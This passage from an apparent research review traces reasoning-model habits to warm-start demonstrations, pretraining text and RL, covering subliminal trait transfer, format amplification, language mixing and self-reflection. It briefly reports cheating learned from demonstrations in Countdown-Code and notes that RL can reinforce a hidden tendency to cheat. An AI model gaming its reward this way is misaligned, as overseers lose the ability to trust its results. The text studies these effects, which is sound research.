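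A Qwen model that learns from another company's model is less likely to pick up hidden traits than a model that learns from one built on the same base model. In DeepSeek's warm start, R1-Zero wrote the original solutions and DeepSeek-V3 helped to rewrite them, and both came from the same base model that DeepSeek then fine-tuned. This does not show that any hidden trait passed to R1, and the human editing may have weakened the effect.

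No published study appears to have given a model a trait in this way and then tracked it through later RL. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through repeated rounds of distillation, in which each student taught the next, and found that the traits usually faded or held steady. Those rounds used no reward, so the results cannot show how RL would affect the traits.

The closest RL experiment put the trait in the judge rather than the demonstrator. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen models to write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge based on the same model, but with a preference for one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. They paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 steps, they detected a shift towards the judge's preferred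 animal in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text and animals. The shifts were small. For example, an effect of 0.035 on their scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%.

When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. This supports the idea that RL changes an irrelevant trait when it is statistically linked to reward. A love of owls should have no such link when the reward comes from a program that checks mathematics answers, so a model that inherited this preference from a warm start would probably keep it, apart from random drift. RL could strengthen a hidden tendency to cheat, because successful cheating earns reward.

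### Demonstrations inside the pretraining text

A model that skips the warm start can still have seen demonstrations during pretraining. R1-Zero's pretraining text included answers written by OpenAI models, which came from ordinary web pages and which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says enabled the model to write plausible solutions for RL to select from.

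The base model's knowledge ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The OpenAI answers in its pretraining text were therefore probably ordinary worked solutions, not the long reasoning with frequent rechecking that R1-Zero later produced. They could still have taught the model to lay out a problem and solve it in steps, which would make early success more likely.

Many developers now deliberately add instructions and worked reasoning to the training data, often near the end of pretraining in a stage called mid-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites this stage as a likely reason why Qwen models respond better to RL than Llama models. It describes experiments in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning did about as well after RL as stronger Qwen base models. *Primitives and Paths*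 (2026) argues that developers should choose mid-training data to teach the skills that RL will need, rather than only to raise test scores before RL.

Bansal and colleagues' original pretraining mixture included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions and answers, so their "direct" runs also involved demonstrations.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, traced what RL does with this material. They pretrained models from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of model-written solutions, each in a recognisable format:

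- TinyGSM contains Python programs written by GPT-3.5.
- OpenMathInstruct1 contains code written by Mixtral-8x7B.
- OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language written by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

They then ran RL on school-level word problems with no SFT in between. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost only in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose fastest during that time. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture shifted to ordinary language, perhaps because it could better solve problems without code. So which demonstrator's style a model ends up using can depend on how well the model can solve problems in that style.

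RL usually moved models to the most accurate format, but not always. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. RL nevertheless moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, and it finished with lower accuracy. The starting proportions cannot explain the different outcomes, and Zhao and colleagues treat the second run as a failure of RL.

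RL also affected details that make no difference to how a program runs. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM sometimes used single and sometimes double quotation marks around the description at the top of a program, but it settled on one kind during RL. The chosen mark probably became more common by chance or because it accompanied something useful. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved more variety. With the higher weight, a model trained on all three sets still wrote some solutions in ordinary language and reached about the same single-attempt accuracy.

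### Why reasoning models mix languages

DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. That explains why the model could write both, but not why it would switch between them mid-solution. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) points out that the reward usually depends on the final answer, not on the language of the reasoning. The paper found that models mixed languages mainly while reasoning, and more so on harder problems, but usually answered in the language of the question.

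*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different stages of training on 500 mathematics problems. The results below are for the Chinese versions.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a language switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RL from human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
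| QwQ-32B-Preview | RL with checkable answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Direct RL | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm start and RL, with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

SFT and human preferences seem to suppress language mixing, and RL on correct answers can bring it back. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints from another model's RL run and found that mixing increased with training. Responses that mixed languages also tended to score higher than others in the same group, so GRPO gave them larger advantages.

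Mixing languages may sometimes help a model reason. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points. On a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, however, the same restriction raised its accuracy. RL may therefore have strengthened a habit that helped on the training problems and carried over to problems where it lowered accuracy.

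R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's description. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero stayed in the other language longer when it switched and wrote about twice as much of its text outside Chinese as R1 did.

Warm-start demonstrations alone did not keep DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter test model to one language during RL. The model had trained on the same warm-start data as R1, but its language consistency gradually declined. Consistency stayed stable when RL included a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

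A developer can also use the reward to teach a language preference. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplied the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning, so a correct answer earned less if the model had reasoned in the wrong language. After RL, both of the paper's models could reason and answer in Cantonese.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero became famous partly for an "aha moment", when it stopped in the middle of a solution and reconsidered its approach. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab, 2025) examined whether RL had created this behaviour. The researchers gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models with no RL, sampled eight responses per question at each of ten levels of randomness, and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again".

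Base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all produced such phrases, the Qwen models most often. Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Liu and colleagues think the differences come from the models' pretraining text. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Qwen already backtracked more than Llama before RL.

Much of this self-reflection was superficial. In one small Qwen model, most of the self-reflection phrases appeared in responses that ended with a wrong answer. Some responses changed a correct answer to a wrong one after rechecking it, and others repeated themselves without reaching an answer. This does not show that rechecking was useless, because a model may recheck more often on problems it finds difficult.

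Liu and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown game. A wrong answer in the right format earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct one earned 1. Until about step 88, the model mainly learned to follow the format and finish within the length limit, so its responses became shorter. It then began to earn more by trying again after a failed attempt, and its responses became longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL turned superficial self-reflection into a more effective kind.

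The study tested only a few small models and relied on matching phrases to detect self-reflection. It excluded "wait" because the word does not always signal reflection, so it provides little evidence about the sharp rise in that word's use late in R1-Zero's training. But it shows that seeing self-reflection during direct RL does not prove that RL created it.

### Tracing a habit to its source

A habit comes from the warm start if changing only the demonstrations changes whether the model has it after the same RL. By this test, the cheating in *Countdown-Code* came from the warm start, as did backtracking in Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model, which learned it even from examples with wrong answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, overfitting to one call syntax also came from SFT, since the original model could use both formats. The "I" in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning very probably came from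 the demonstrations, because DeepSeek put it there deliberately. The task-specific patterns that Zeng and colleagues suspect are less certain, since no one has identified them in the model's rollouts.

The equivalent test for pretraining is to change only the pretraining text. *Echo Chamber* did this for solution formats and found that the pretraining mixture could determine which format RL amplified. The evidence for the source of Qwen's self-reflection is weaker. The Sea AI Lab study found the habit before RL but could not identify the text it came from, and Qwen's developers have not released their synthetic mathematics and code data. The same kind of habit can also have different sources in different models, as with backtracking, which Qwen's base model already had and Llama had to learn from demonstrations.

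Language mixing has no single source. Pretraining on two languages makes it possible, demonstrations can reduce it, and the reward determines whether it returns.

R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work is the hardest to trace to a source. Its base model's pretraining text probably included no reasoning from OpenAI's later models, but ordinary worked solutions and web discussions also contain corrections and second attempts. RL clearly made rechecking much more common, though the first examples may have come from people, other models, or unusual combinations that R1-Zero happened to produce during training.
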